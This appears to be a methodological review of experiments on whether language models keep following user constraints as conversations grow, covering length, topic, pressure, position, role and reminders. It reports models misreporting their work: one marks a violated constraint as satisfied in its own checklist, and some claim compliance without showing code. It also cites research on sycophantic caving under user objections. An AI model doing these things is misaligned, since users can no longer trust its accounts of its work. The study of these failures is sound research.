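The number of turns can't explain these gaps, and length probably can't either, although the arms were matched by characters rather than tokens, and a tokenizer may split nonsense words into more pieces than English or code. A change of topic is harder to exclude. In both arms, a message before each probe told the model to set the coding task aside for an unrelated question. Lorem ipsum has no topic, though, so only the real session involved a change of topic. Ding and colleagues tested the effect of this message at one late point with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap was 1.18 without the message and about 1.1 with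 it, so the message didn't create the drift.

#### The true history against other histories

Two further controls replaced the true history with a shuffled real session or an unrelated one. The scores differed from those after the true history by only 0.018 and 0.013, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The shift in the model's manner therefore comes from something real sessions have in common, and depends little on the details of one project or the order of events. This means an unrelated real conversation is not neutral filler in a compliance test.

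Relevant history does matter for other kinds of probe. In a separate test, Ding and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 continue the coding work and checked the details of its next action against what had happened in the session. They compared the real history with an equally long one from an unrelated task. The real history improved the score by 0.324 when its recent work was of the same type as the next step, but by only 0.024 when it wasn't. These averages are rough because they come from 7 and 10 pairs of replies, but they show the problem with on-topic filler, which can supply file names and error messages that the model needs.

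#### Drift at the first checkpoint

If length caused the drift, the gap should grow during a session. Ding and colleagues ran 57 sessions, mainly on Claude Sonnet 5, and found that the gap was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly. When the start of one session was examined more closely, the timing differed by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single message, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost none after five messages and 0.68 after 25.

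This is weaker evidence against an effect of length than it seems. The main runs used a fixed window of about 30,000 characters from the session, so the input wasn't much longer at later checkpoints. When Ding and colleagues used whole histories, the gap changed by 0.01 from beginning to end, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.18. The average gap in the 57 sessions was only 0.165, so the interval includes changes large enough to double the gap or eliminate it.

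#### How much depends on the judge

That average of 0.165 comes from one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across five judges from different model families, the average ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, so some judges rated Claude Sonnet 5 as sounding more like a typical assistant after a real session than after filler. The combined estimate was 0.037. The judges agreed, however, on which models drifted most. The gap also varied widely between models, with the main judge's ratings giving 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

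A test scored by a program instead of a judge measures compliance more directly. Its probe asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting. Four Claude models complied between 18 and 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler of the same length. The instruction was in the probe, so the instruction distance was zero. Models from other companies mostly kept complying, although several wrote much longer replies. Newer models often follow strict formats almost perfectly. A short reminder before the probe restored most of the lost compliance. So for the older Claude models, the content of a conversation can greatly reduce compliance when length and distance are the same.

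### Can one unrelated request displace a constraint?

People who build software with AI sometimes report that a rule they had established disappears when the model rewrites a file for some other reason. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, tested this with a four-turn conversation:

1. The user asks for a small shopping-cart program.
2. The user tells the model to store all money as whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents, and forbids decimal types.
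3. The user asks for a function that returns the three most expensive items, which has nothing to do with how the program stores money.
4. The user asks for the complete program.

Sato ran this test ten times with Claude Sonnet 5 and ten times with ChatGPT 5.5. Two of the 20 records were defective. In 17 of the other 18, the model obeyed the rule when the user first stated it, as the test required. In two of those 17, the final reply claimed that the program still followed the rule but didn't show the code. The remaining 15 programs all followed it. The model had rewritten seven of these programs in full at the third turn, so a full rewrite didn't by itself make the model break the rule.

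In ten more trials, the third message told the model to rename and reorganise the program. Eight trials passed the first check, and the final program followed the rule in all eight.

No failures in 15 trials is still compatible with a fairly high failure rate. Assuming the trials are independent, Sato calculates a 95% upper limit of 18% for the first set and 31% for the second. The test was also easy. The rule had a message to itself, only one request came between it and the final request, and the program in view already followed the rule, so the model could comply by copying. The third request was irrelevant to the rule but concerned the same shopping cart, so the topic never changed. The result is evidence against the idea that any new request tends to make a model drop an earlier rule, but it doesn't show what happens after a change of subject or after fifty turns.

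### What each control can rule out

None of these experiments fills all four cells of the two-by-two design for a standing constraint. Each control answers a narrower question.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated turns compared with no history | If scores don't fall, large harm from either the switch or that amount of length, unless two effects cancel | If scores do fall, which of the two is responsible |
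| Switched history compared with same-task history of equal length | Length as the cause of the difference | Whether the switch does harm or the same-task examples help |
| All turns joined in one message | The wording and number of requests as the whole cause | Whether separate turns or the model's earlier replies cause the rest |
| Meaningless text with the same length and turn structure | Length and turn count as the cause of any difference from a real history | Which feature of the real history matters, including its topic |
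| Shuffled or unrelated real sessions | The details and order of one particular history | What real sessions have in common, such as their style |
| The same announcement of a new topic in every arm | Differences in how clearly the user marks the switch | What happens when the user changes the subject without warning |
| One irrelevant request between the constraint and the probe | Frequent displacement by a single request, given enough trials | Longer gaps and real changes of topic |
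| All four cells of the two-by-two design | Confusing the effect of length with the effect of a switch | Whether the on-topic filler helps or misleads the model |

An experimenter who has a fresh-context baseline and a long arm with unrelated filler, and can add only one more arm, should probably add a short one that changes topic. It uses a few hundred tokens per conversation. If compliance falls nearly as far there as in the long arm, length isn't needed to explain most of the drop.

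## Separating length from harder requests and added constraints

Later requests in a conversation are often harder than earlier ones, even when the topic stays the same. A user may first ask what a rental deposit is, then ask about both parties' rights and deadlines, then revise that request because the budget has changed, and finally ask for a moving-day checklist, which lends itself to bullet points even though the user has banned them.

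### The same probe at every length

The basic remedy is to copy the conversation at several lengths and add the same probe to each copy. The probe has to make sense on its own, because a request like "Make it more detailed" is a different task at turn 3 than at turn 30, even though the wording is the same.

A change of request can also raise a score. In Kruthof's test with research proposals, one score measured how well a proposal discussed alternatives. The last message asked for two alternatives by name. In pressured runs with two of the models, this score rose by 1.42 points on a 0-to-4 scale between the fifth and sixth turns. A plot of all six turns would show a sudden recovery unrelated to length.

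A single probe shows only how the model handles one request, so it's better to use several and rotate them across the lengths. Here is a rotation with four conversations and four probes, A to D:

| Conversation | 2 turns | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

Every column contains all four probes, so the average difficulty is the same at every length. This design takes 16 replies, while sending every probe at every length of every conversation takes 64. The larger design is worth the money if the budget allows, because it shows the drop in compliance for each probe separately.

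Even a fixed probe can hide decay if it is too easy or too hard. Suppose that a long conversation cuts the odds of compliance to a third on every probe:

| Probe | Short conversation | Long conversation | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | 99% | 97% | 2 points |
| Compare three job offers | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| Write a moving-day checklist | 4% | 1% | 3 points |

The conversation does the same harm in each row, but the harm is easy to see only for the job question. (The numbers are invented.) Kruthof ran into the lower limit of compliance in a small trial with coding tasks. Gemini Flash-Lite failed to comply fully in 19 of 20 runs with a single request and in 16 of 20 after several turns of pressure. Without the single-request runs for comparison, the 16 failures would look like a severe effect of the conversation.

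A pilot run in a fresh context can identify probes with scores high enough for a decline to show. The experimenter should then measure the fresh-context baseline again with new replies, because some of the chosen probes will have scored well in the pilot by luck, and their scores would drop on the next run at any conversation length.

### Requests that revise earlier ones

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* separates the harm done by a revision from the difficulty of the revised task. The researchers adapted 414 of the tasks that Laban and colleagues had split over several turns. In one, a chef buys 4 bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound, and the model must calculate the total cost, $300. After giving the number of bags, the user either goes straight on to the remaining facts or first does one of three things: asks two clarifying questions about the number of bags,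 suggests 2 bags and confirms the change, or suggests 2 bags and then drops the idea.

A matched single-turn control puts everything still in force into one message. For the confirmed change, the message just lists 2 bags. A second kind of control also uses one message, but keeps the original text and appends the suggestion and the decision. The table gives average accuracy over eight models.

| Version | Right answer in the example | One message | Several turns |
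|---|---|---|---|
| Original task, no interruption | $300 | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Revised task, stated directly | $150 | 90.9% | – |
| Two clarifying questions | $300 | – | 51.0% |
| Change suggested and confirmed | $150 | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Change suggested and dropped | $300 | 84.2% | 47.4% |

The revised tasks were about as easy as the originals, so task difficulty can't explain the lower scores after a revision. Adding a suggestion and a decision lowered scores by 6 to 8 points even within a single message. Models seem to mix up which version applies. Across ten models, about 60% of the new errors after a dropped suggestion were in replies that contained the dropped detail. In one case, the user rejected a raise to $0.90 per task, but GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 in its calculation.

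The arm with clarifying questions adds as many user messages as the arms with a suggestion, so it is a fairer baseline than the uninterrupted conversation. A dropped suggestion lowered performance by 8.1 points compared with the uninterrupted conversation, but by only 3.6 points compared with the arm with clarifying questions.

The 4.4-point loss from the clarifying questions could be an effect of length, but it is very uneven. More than half of it comes from three models on programming tasks, including Claude Sonnet 5, which fell from 88% to 58%. On database tasks, six of the eight models did slightly better after the questions. The content of the questions may also lower scores. For example, asking how the number of bags enters the calculation could prompt a model to start calculating before it knows the price.

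The researchers extended each conversation with four open models by up to four blocks to see whether the harm builds up. Each block has two user messages, either two clarifying questions or a new suggestion that the user then drops. They also added clarifying questions after a single decision to see whether its effect persists.

| Blocks added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 47.6% | 44.0% | 41.5% | 40.1% | 39.5% |
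| Dropped suggestions | 47.6% | 32.2% | 27.1% | 25.9% | 26.8% |
| Clarifying questions after a dropped suggestion | 31.4% | 30.1% | 28.6% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| Clarifying questions after a confirmed change | 40.9% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 37.4% |

The top row is the closest to a test of length, because the task stays the same while the conversation grows by eight user messages and their replies. Accuracy falls by 8 points, with a smaller drop after each block. With dropped suggestions, it falls by 21 points over the same number of added turns, so most of that loss comes from what the user said.

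Accuracy didn't recover in the last two rows, even though the decision was further and further back. The confusion may still have weakened, because clarifying questions lower accuracy on their own and could have hidden a partial recovery.

For a compliance test, the matched control is a message that lists every constraint still in force and ends with the probe. This extends the fresh-context baseline to conversations where constraints are added or withdrawn. An experimenter who doesn't want to study these changes should keep them out of the filler.

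### Requests that push against the constraint

Kruthof's benchmark, DriftBench, provides the clearest example of models breaking constraints they can still recite. It has 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints and a list of banned moves. In one arm, the model gets the brief and writes a final proposal straight away. In the neutral and pressured arms, it writes a first idea and then receives four messages, which say "Continue." in the neutral arm and press for changes in the pressured arm. It then gets the same request for a final proposal as in the first arm.

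After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the constraints. Because the copy still contained the brief, this tests whether the model can find and reproduce the constraints when its proposal departs from them, rather than whether it remembers them. In all 1,423 runs whose last restatement was complete, the model got at least 80% of the items right.

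One brief, for a study of measles outbreaks, excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini Flash-Lite set the limit at 1,000 in both its first and last proposals, and the last ended with a checklist that marked the constraint as satisfied. Yet when asked to restate the brief after the fifth turn, the model gave the limit as 10,000.

Kruthof's knows-but-violates rate is the share of pressured runs in which the model's restatement is correct but its proposal is not fully compliant. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

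#### How much this shows about length

No conversation filled more than 6.3% of the model's context window, so no constraint had dropped out of the input, and the restatements rule out simple forgetting. But using a small share of the window doesn't by itself make length harmless. The 6.3% comes from a conversation of about 8,000 tokens with Llama-3.3-70B, and conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has a larger window, averaged almost 20,000. Du and colleagues found large losses on reasoning tasks at such lengths.

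The comparison between arms is better evidence. Pressure lowers the score by about a third of a point whether the comparison is with "Continue." or with a single request, so the four neutral messages had almost no effect. The effect of pressure was also about the same after Kruthof adjusted for the number of tokens. In turn-by-turn judgments, Flash-Lite's share of non-compliant proposals rose from 42% at the first turn to 79% at the second, right after the first demand, and reached 87% by the fifth. A gradual effect of length would not produce such a jump. GPT-5.4's adherence hardly changed.

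Flash-Lite's 42% also shows that the knows-but-violates rate does not measure decay, because the rate includes constraints that the model broke from the start, as in the measles study.

Human ratings of the neutral arm are less clear. The average adherence score was 3.69 for single requests, 3.00 after neutral turns and 2.59 under pressure, so more than half of the drop appeared with neutral turns alone. The raters scored only 14 neutral runs, so this may be chance. Kruthof also warns that "Continue." isn't inert, because it invites the model to elaborate.

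#### Judges and truncated replies

The violation rates depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about half a point lower than Opus did, and with GPT-5.4 as the judge the rates ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. Most pressured proposals scored 3 or 4, at the boundary for non-compliance, so a slightly stricter judge changes many verdicts. But the gap between judges was about the same with and without pressure, so the measured effect of pressure depends less on the judge than the rates do.

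Opus judged that the model had stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it in 91% of the cases. Human raters were harsher, finding a clear violation in 2 of 26 proposals written in response to a single request and in 15 of 41 written under pressure.

Output limits caused two more problems. A cap of 4,096 tokens cut off at least one message in 221 of 304 runs with Sonnet 4.6. Kruthof reran part of the test with a higher cap, and Sonnet's knows-but-violates rate was 66% instead of 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. A lower cap on restatements cut off most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so its measured recall of the items was only 81%. Recall rose to 100% with a higher cap, which showed that the missing items were due to truncation rather than forgetting.

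### Fixing the number of constraints

Users also add constraints during a conversation, so longer conversations tend to have more constraints in force. Canaverde and colleagues report that in the SEQUOR regimes that add constraints, accuracy drops noticeably at the turns that introduce new ones.

Part of any such drop can come from the scoring method. If a reply counts only when it satisfies every constraint, and the model satisfies each one independently 95% of the time, the score is 95% with one constraint, 86% with three and 74% with six. Xu and colleagues score whole tasks this way but also report the share of individual constraints satisfied, which doesn't fall just because there are more constraints.

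Constraints can also make each other harder to follow. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an earlier test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed a 79-character limit on lines of code 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% of the time alongside five other style rules. Such a result can't show whether the model lost track of the rule or whether the six rules were hard to satisfy together.

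Kutomanov's own test uses rules that don't interfere with each other. Each rule replaces one word with another, such as "lake" with "stone", in a meaningless list of nouns, and a program checks every replacement. The test gave GPT-4o mini 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words, for a total of 642,430 replacements. Each doubling of the number of rules cut the odds of a correct replacement by about a third when the text length, the share of words to replace and the rule's place in the list were held constant.

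The number of rules still does not fully measure the load. With eight rules and a text containing only eight different words, all of which needed replacing, the model got about half of the replacements right. With eight rules and 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right, although the text was longer. Kutomanov estimates that GPT-4o mini can apply 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy in the easiest conditions, but only 18 or 19 when it must replace every word. The filler and the probe in a compliance test should therefore trigger the constraints equally often in every arm.

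In a third of the requests, GPT-4o mini lost its place in the text, for example by skipping lines, and Kutomanov counted every replacement after that point as wrong. Doubling the text length multiplied the odds of this by about eleven, while the number of rules made no difference. So some of the apparent decline in rule-following on longer texts is a failure to copy the text. The model dates from 2024, and Kutomanov doesn't assume other models follow the same pattern.

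The simplest design keeps the number of constraints fixed at every length. To study the number too, the experimenter can cross it with length, for example by testing one and six constraints in both short and long conversations. The same method can cross constraint type with difficulty. All the constraints should come at the start, so that none is closer to the probe than the others, and one target constraint should appear in every arm. Scoring that constraint separately shows whether length reduces compliance more when the model has five other constraints to follow. The extra constraints add text, so the one-constraint arms need neutral sentences of the same length in their place.

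### What the model would do anyway

Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, uses the same kind of substitution to measure the influence of a single constraint. Zhu runs the full set of instructions, then reruns them with one constraint replaced by a neutral placeholder of the same length in the same position. The constraint's effect is the difference between the two compliance rates, which is the earlier *C* − *N* with length and layout held fixed. Deleting the constraint instead may not be good enough. Deletion and replacement agreed on six of the ten constraints Zhu compared, which is no better than chance, though ten is a very small sample.

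Zhu sorts constraints into five states, treating compliance of 0.8 or more as high and an effect within 0.2 of zero as zero. The last column shows how the states apply to a test of length.

| Compliance | Effect | Zhu's term | Meaning for a test of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Positive | Adopted | The constraint has influence to lose |
| High | About zero | Redundant | The model would comply anyway, so a flat curve shows little |
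| Low | Positive | Underpowered | The constraint works, but the probe is hard |
| Low | About zero | Inert | The constraint has no influence left to lose |
| Any | Negative | Adverse | Stating the constraint makes compliance less likely |

A constraint can change state as a conversation grows. In the earlier example, where the filler was in plain paragraphs, an adopted constraint became redundant even though compliance stayed at 90%.

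Zhu's paper mainly studies constraints that models keep following after the user has withdrawn them. The user asks for a Python program, adds requirements such as an empty helper function with a given name, and later cancels one of them. The small model Qwen3-8B still wrote the cancelled function in 1% of programs when the user had set two such requirements, 24% with five and 40% with eight. Each requirement came in its own message, so more requirements also meant longer conversations. But adding up to eight turns after the cancellation didn't detectably raise the rate, so the number of requirements is the likelier cause. A stronger model, Qwen3-Max, made no such mistakes in 600 programs.

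The same experiment would be a poor test of decay. Compliance with the constraints still in force averaged 98.3%, largely because an empty function is easy to add, so a moderate loss of the constraints' influence might not show up.

Small changes in influence are also hard to measure. Zhu applied the method to 60 placebo sentences about administrative matters, which should have had no effect on the code. With ten replies per version, some of the sentences still appeared to change compliance by as much as 0.3.

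## Moving the constraint earlier or later

An experimenter can keep the filler, the probe and the number of constraints fixed and state the same constraint earlier or later in the conversation. This adds no text, so total length can't explain a difference in compliance. But moving a constraint closer to the probe also moves it further from the start, and no experiment can separate the linear effects of those two changes. The move can also change who states the constraint, what it seems to apply to and how many replies it covers.

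### The sliding procedure

Take the earlier rule about giving prices in euros, with 40 scripted turns about rivers and kings and a probe about the cost of a train ticket. The user could state the rule in any of these places:

| Where the user states the rule | Replies between the rule and the probe | Same message as the probe? |
|---|---|---|
| End of message 1 | 40 | No |
| End of message 11 | 30 | No |
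| End of message 21 | 20 | No |
| End of message 31 | 10 | No |
| End of message 40 | 1 | No |
| Message 41, just before the question | 0 | Yes |

1. Write the whole conversation without the constraint, leaving a slot in each of the chosen messages.
2. Put the constraint in one slot and neutral sentences of the same length in the others, so that every message keeps its length.
3. Read each version from start to finish. If the constraint sounds odd in one slot, rewrite the text around that slot in every version.
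4. Add a version with neutral sentences in all the slots. This is the no-constraint baseline, and it serves for every position because the versions differ in nothing else.
5. Confirm in a pilot run that the constraint changes the replies in at least one position. Temkit's test of position failed here, because the turns being moved had no noticeable effect anywhere.

Step 3 affects more than style because a constraint's position can change how it reads. "Never use bullet points" sounds like a preference in the first message but like a complaint after 30 bulleted replies, and a model may be more likely to follow a complaint. "From now on" also sounds odd in the same message as the last question.

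Moving the rule can change how many replies in the history violate it, even when the replies stay the same. Suppose every second reply in a 40-turn script contains bullets. The history contains 20 violations if the user bans bullets at the end of message 1, but five if the ban comes at the end of message 31. The euro rule avoids this problem because none of the filler replies mentions a price. If the model writes its own replies, an early rule also changes their content, so the arms no longer share a history.

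A rule at the end of a question about the Danube could seem to apply only to that answer, so it should include the words "in all your replies".

System prompts are hard to move because some chat formats accept them only at the start. Comparing a rule in the system prompt with the same rule in message 40 therefore changes both the rule's role and its position. Comparing the system prompt with the first user message is a better way to test the effect of role. The experimenter can test position by moving the rule between user messages.

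In the last row of the table, the rule and the probe are in the same message. An extra arm in which the user sends them as two consecutive messages would show whether that matters.

### Separating place from role

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested which of two contradictory instructions a model follows, such as naming every field in snake_case or in camelCase. They kept the wording fixed and varied the order of the instructions, the chat role of the message (system, user or tool) and a text label such as "Operator policy for this deployment." A program scored almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. The Qwen models ran with and without reasoning, making 26 set-ups in all.

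Models favored the first instruction much more when both instructions were in the same message. They followed it in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either instruction, compared with 23% to 63% when the same instructions came in separate messages. With separate messages, the later instruction clearly won in 16 of the 26 set-ups. The shared message also contained the task, which might have caused the difference, but the first instruction still won 64% to 89% of the time when the two shared a system message and the task came separately.

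The results for place and role differed by model family. The operator's rule, an instruction from whoever deploys the model, went in the system message for Qwen and in the equivalent developer message for gpt-oss, a pair of open models from OpenAI.

| Comparison | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later instruction wins, neither from the operator | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| Operator's rule wins when it comes first | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
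| Gain for the operator's rule from coming last | 20–48 points | Not possible | 12–20 points |
| Effect of the real system or developer role, compared with a labelled user message, in tool and file tasks | −6 to −49 points | −9 to −30 points | −11 to −14 points |

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to give system messages the highest priority, then developer messages, then user messages, which may explain why the gpt-oss models follow the operator's rule so much better. The model families differ in other ways too, such as their chat formats.

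The last row is surprising because models were less likely to follow the rule when it was in the system role. Laddha and colleagues point out a confound. When tools are available, the chat formats put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so moving the rule to a user message also moved it from beside those descriptions to after them. In formatting tasks, which had no task tools, the drop didn't appear in any of the 26 set-ups, and the developer role improved gpt-oss's results by 11 to 14 points. The drop may therefore have little to do with the role itself.

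The task's position also matters. Qwen 3 followed the later of two conflicting instructions 17 to 29 points less often when both came before the task than when the task came first or between them. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the model may treat an instruction after the task as a correction to it. An experiment that moves the constraint earlier or later should therefore keep it on the same side of the probe in every arm.

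#### Placing an instruction inside realistic text

Most of these instructions were a single line. For 50 of the scenarios, Laddha and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 write realistic text to surround the instruction: an operator's prompt, a user's message, a file and a page of saved notes. Each had one slot for the instruction, with at least 20% of the words before it and at least 20% after it. Otherwise, an instruction at the very end of a message would be late in both the message and the conversation, making it hard to separate the effects of the two.

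Three more rules for the surrounding text are worth borrowing. It had to read naturally with any of the scenario's five possible instructions in the slot. It could not include anyone's endorsement of the instruction, as one draft did by saying that a colleague had confirmed it. It also could not contain facts that favoured some options over others. For example, if one option was to look up a project's owners in a file, the text could not say that the file was out of date.

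Putting the instructions into realistic text lowered the success of the operator's rule by 15 to 30 points on gpt-oss when that rule came first. On Qwen, success rose in some cases and fell in others. Results from bare one-line rules may therefore not carry over to a real system prompt.

#### How far the results apply to compliance

These percentages leave out replies that followed neither instruction, so they aren't compliance rates. Counting every usable reply lowers gpt-oss-20b's figure for the operator's rule from 63% to 35%. The experiment also always uses two instructions that can't both be obeyed. But a user who bans bullet points and later asks about job offers hasn't contradicted the ban, so a model has less reason to favour the later message. The conversations were only a few messages long, so they can't show what happens when 40 turns separate the rule from the probe.

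### System prompt, user message or tool description

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. The rules didn't contradict each other and were mostly about words to include or avoid. Eliav put them in one block, either in the system prompt or at the start of the user message that asked for the essay. The block came right before the task in both cases, so distance can't explain the results.

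Moving a block of 160 rules to the user message raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 points for Qwen 35B. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 points for Qwen 27B, and made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 5. The average change over the five models is close to zero, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that placement doesn't matter.

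The smallest of these effects is doubtful. Each placement had only 80 replies per model at 160 rules, and a gap of 1.8 points is distinguishable from zero only if every rule in every reply counts as a separate observation. Rules within one reply tend to succeed or fail together, so the uncertainty is larger. The result for Gemini may also reflect something other than rule-following, since some of its replies contained no essay, only what looked like a fragment of its private checking of the rules. Even the larger effects can't be attributed to the role alone, because the user version also puts the rules in the same message as the task.

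*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested a procedural instruction to open files one at a time instead of passing them all to a batch tool. Shin measured compliance from the log of tool calls, a sensible choice because models often wrote that they would follow the procedure and then didn't. Across 192 sessions, Shin put the instruction in the system prompt, the user message or a tool description, or repeated it. Compliance ranged from 26% with the instruction in the tool description to 65% with repetition.

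The upper figure reflects more than placement, since repetition also means the model sees the rule more times. The tool description is also a special case. Its text normally explains what a tool does, so a model may read an instruction there as documentation.

Shin calls the effect of position small because it explained 8.9% of the variance in compliance, compared with 35.8% for the content of the instruction. Content means the framing, such as adding "do NOT batch read", an appeal to authority or a deadline. These percentages are easy to misread, because a factor can explain little of the variance and still change the compliance rate a lot. Suppose that each session either complies or doesn't, and that the four placements have compliance rates of 26%, 55%, 55% and 65% (the middle two are invented). Placement then explains only about 8.5% of the variance, although the best and worst placements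 differ by 39 points. The rest of the variance is among sessions with the same placement.

The ratio also depends on which framings and placements the experimenter chose. If the four framings were nearly identical, content would seem to hardly matter. Shin gives the same two percentages for a separate experiment of 240 sessions that varied only the framing and the model, so it's unclear whether both figures come from the same sessions. The rates for each placement are more useful to a developer than the ratio.

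### One turn earlier

Moving an instruction one turn earlier can weaken it. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects. In the benchmark, the model answers a question, the user objects and the model replies again. The objection ends with a demand for a concise reply, included only to make scoring easier. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues moved this demand, word for word, from the objection to the original question.

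They also ran a multiple-choice version with a stricter demand for a single letter, and worded the demand slightly differently in the two places. The table gives the length in characters of the reply to the objection, which shows how well the demand worked.

| Model and question type | No demand | Demand in the objection | Demand in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, open questions | 915 | 175 | 509 |
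| Qwen3-4B, open questions | 1,495 | 276 | 797 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 483 | 1 | 284 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 492 | 1 | 1 |

When the demand came one turn earlier, it shortened replies to open questions by only a little over half as much. For Qwen3-4B, this drop in effect is probably smaller than it looks, because a length limit cut off most of its replies in the version without a demand.

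This looks like very fast compliance decay, but "Just give me the correct answer" at the end of a question may apply only to that question, in which case a long reply to the later objection doesn't violate the instruction. A version that asked for concise replies throughout the conversation would separate the two explanations.

The audit was mainly about caving, where the model adopts the user's answer. Moving the demand to the question reduced caving by 5.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B on open questions. For Qwen3-4B the change was 0.7 points, and an equivalence test ruled out an effect larger than 4.5 points. On 36 multiple-choice questions, the move raised caving by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 for Qwen3-4B. The multiple-choice result is suggestive at best, because the difference between those two models is significant by itself (*p* = 0.0059) but not after correction for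 all 41 comparisons in the paper.

Any experiment with automatic scoring faces the same risk, since it usually needs an instruction about the format of the reply. That instruction should stay in the probe, because it can change the result if it moves with the constraint or appears in different turns across arms.

The neutral sentences in a sliding experiment need a pilot run too, because even a harmless sentence may affect the model's answers. In one control, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues added to the user's objection a remark that the user had been looking at the question again that evening. Llama-3.1-8B then caved on 70.0% of multiple-choice questions, up from 59.5%, though this could be noise because the model had only 38 questions. On open questions, the same remark changed almost nothing.

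### Place in a list, a message and a conversation

Two experiments found no clear effect of a constraint's position, but neither moved a constraint between turns. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) gave several open models 538 requests, each with up to ten instructions in shuffled order. Llama-3.3-70B followed 88% of the instructions when there were two and 66% when there were ten. The models generally followed the middle instructions no less often than the first or last, and no pattern held across the models. This is evidence against the explanation that longer lists do worse because models neglect the middle.

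This may be consistent with the strong advantage of the first instruction in *Position, Role or Label?*. Elder and colleagues screened out direct contradictions, although some of the remaining combinations were hard to satisfy together. Order may determine which of two incompatible instructions a model drops, but matter much less when the model can follow both.

The other null result comes from McMillan, who moved a commenting rule from line 2 to line 250 of a coding agent's configuration file. The test had a 99% chance of detecting a shift of 10 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely. But the Bayesian analysis supported the absence of an effect only for file size and contradictions, not for position, and a difference of a few points remains quite possible.

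Within McMillan's sessions, the odds that the agent included the required comment fell by about 5.6% with each further function it wrote. At a constant rate, the odds at the fifteenth function would be 45% of those at the first. The actual decline was uneven and depended on the task, and half of the first omissions came by about the fourth function. McMillan noticed this trend only during the analysis. The trend can't be attributed to distance, because later functions may differ in kind and the agent can see its own earlier omissions. But it shows why a null result within the file doesn't rule out a decline over the session.

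A constraint's positions in a list, a message and a conversation are different variables. Moving a short rule from first to tenth in a list shifts it by perhaps 150 tokens, and its neighbours are still rules from the same speaker. Moving it within a long message can shift it much further and put it on the other side of the task description. Moving it to another turn changes which replies come after it and how its order should be interpreted. People change their minds between messages, so a later message can reasonably replace an earlier one, whereas the tenth rule in a list doesn't normally cancel the first. This could be why models usually follow the first of two contradictory instructions within a message, but often follow the second when they come in separate messages.

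None of these experiments moves a single unopposed constraint through dozens of turns, which would be the most direct test of whether distance reduces compliance. A modest version needs four arms, with the euro rule as the first or last sentence of either message 1 or message 40. If both messages are the same length, this design separates the effect of the rule's place in the conversation from the effect of its place in the message. An experimenter who always puts the rule last in the message can't tell whether a model favours recent turns or just the ends of messages.

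## Repeating the constraint

An experimenter can also leave the constraint in its original position and repeat it later. If compliance has fallen and the reminder restores it in a conversation of the same total length, length alone can't explain the loss.

Robinette and colleagues came close to this comparison in a recovery test. The user stated a constraint in the first message, and the scripted replies obeyed it except for one violation five turns before the probe. The model wrote the next four replies itself. In the reminder arm, the user repeated the constraint after each reply that broke it. These are the compliance rates for Gemma 2 27B:

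| Length | No reminder | Reminder after each violation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 73.9% | 78.9% | 5.0 points |
| 50 turns | 31.8% | 76.4% | 44.6 points |

Going from 10 to 50 turns lowered compliance by 42 points without reminders and by less than 3 with them. About nine tenths of the improvement from reminders at 50 turns came from style rules, such as starting each reply with "Indeed". Compliance with those rules rose from 1.5% to 87.7%. Without reminders, the other three models' compliance fell less over the longer conversations, and reminders raised it by only 4 to 7 points at 50 turns.

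The 10-turn row matters because a reminder, like a boost in attention, can raise compliance regardless of what lowered it. If the reminder had helped as much at 10 turns as at 50, the gain at 50 would be little evidence of what caused the decline.

Reminders sometimes help even when performance has not declined. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had three models play customers with fixed goals in simulated shop and airline conversations. Another model rated from 1 to 5 how well each customer kept to its goal. Without reminders, the ratings were steady or rose slightly, but restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 still raised the averages from 2.69–2.86 to 3.30–3.42. In Ding and colleagues' tests of coding sessions, Claude Opus 4.1 had shown no drift in how it talked about itself, but a short reminder raised its score from 0.93 to 2.77 out of 3.

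### The arms

A reminder changes at least three things besides the distance to the latest statement of the constraint. The constraint appears twice, which may make it seem more important. The reminder also interrupts the filler, and any interruption might break a pattern the model has picked up from its earlier replies. Finally, the reminder makes the conversation longer than in the other arms, unless the experimenter adds text of equal length to them.

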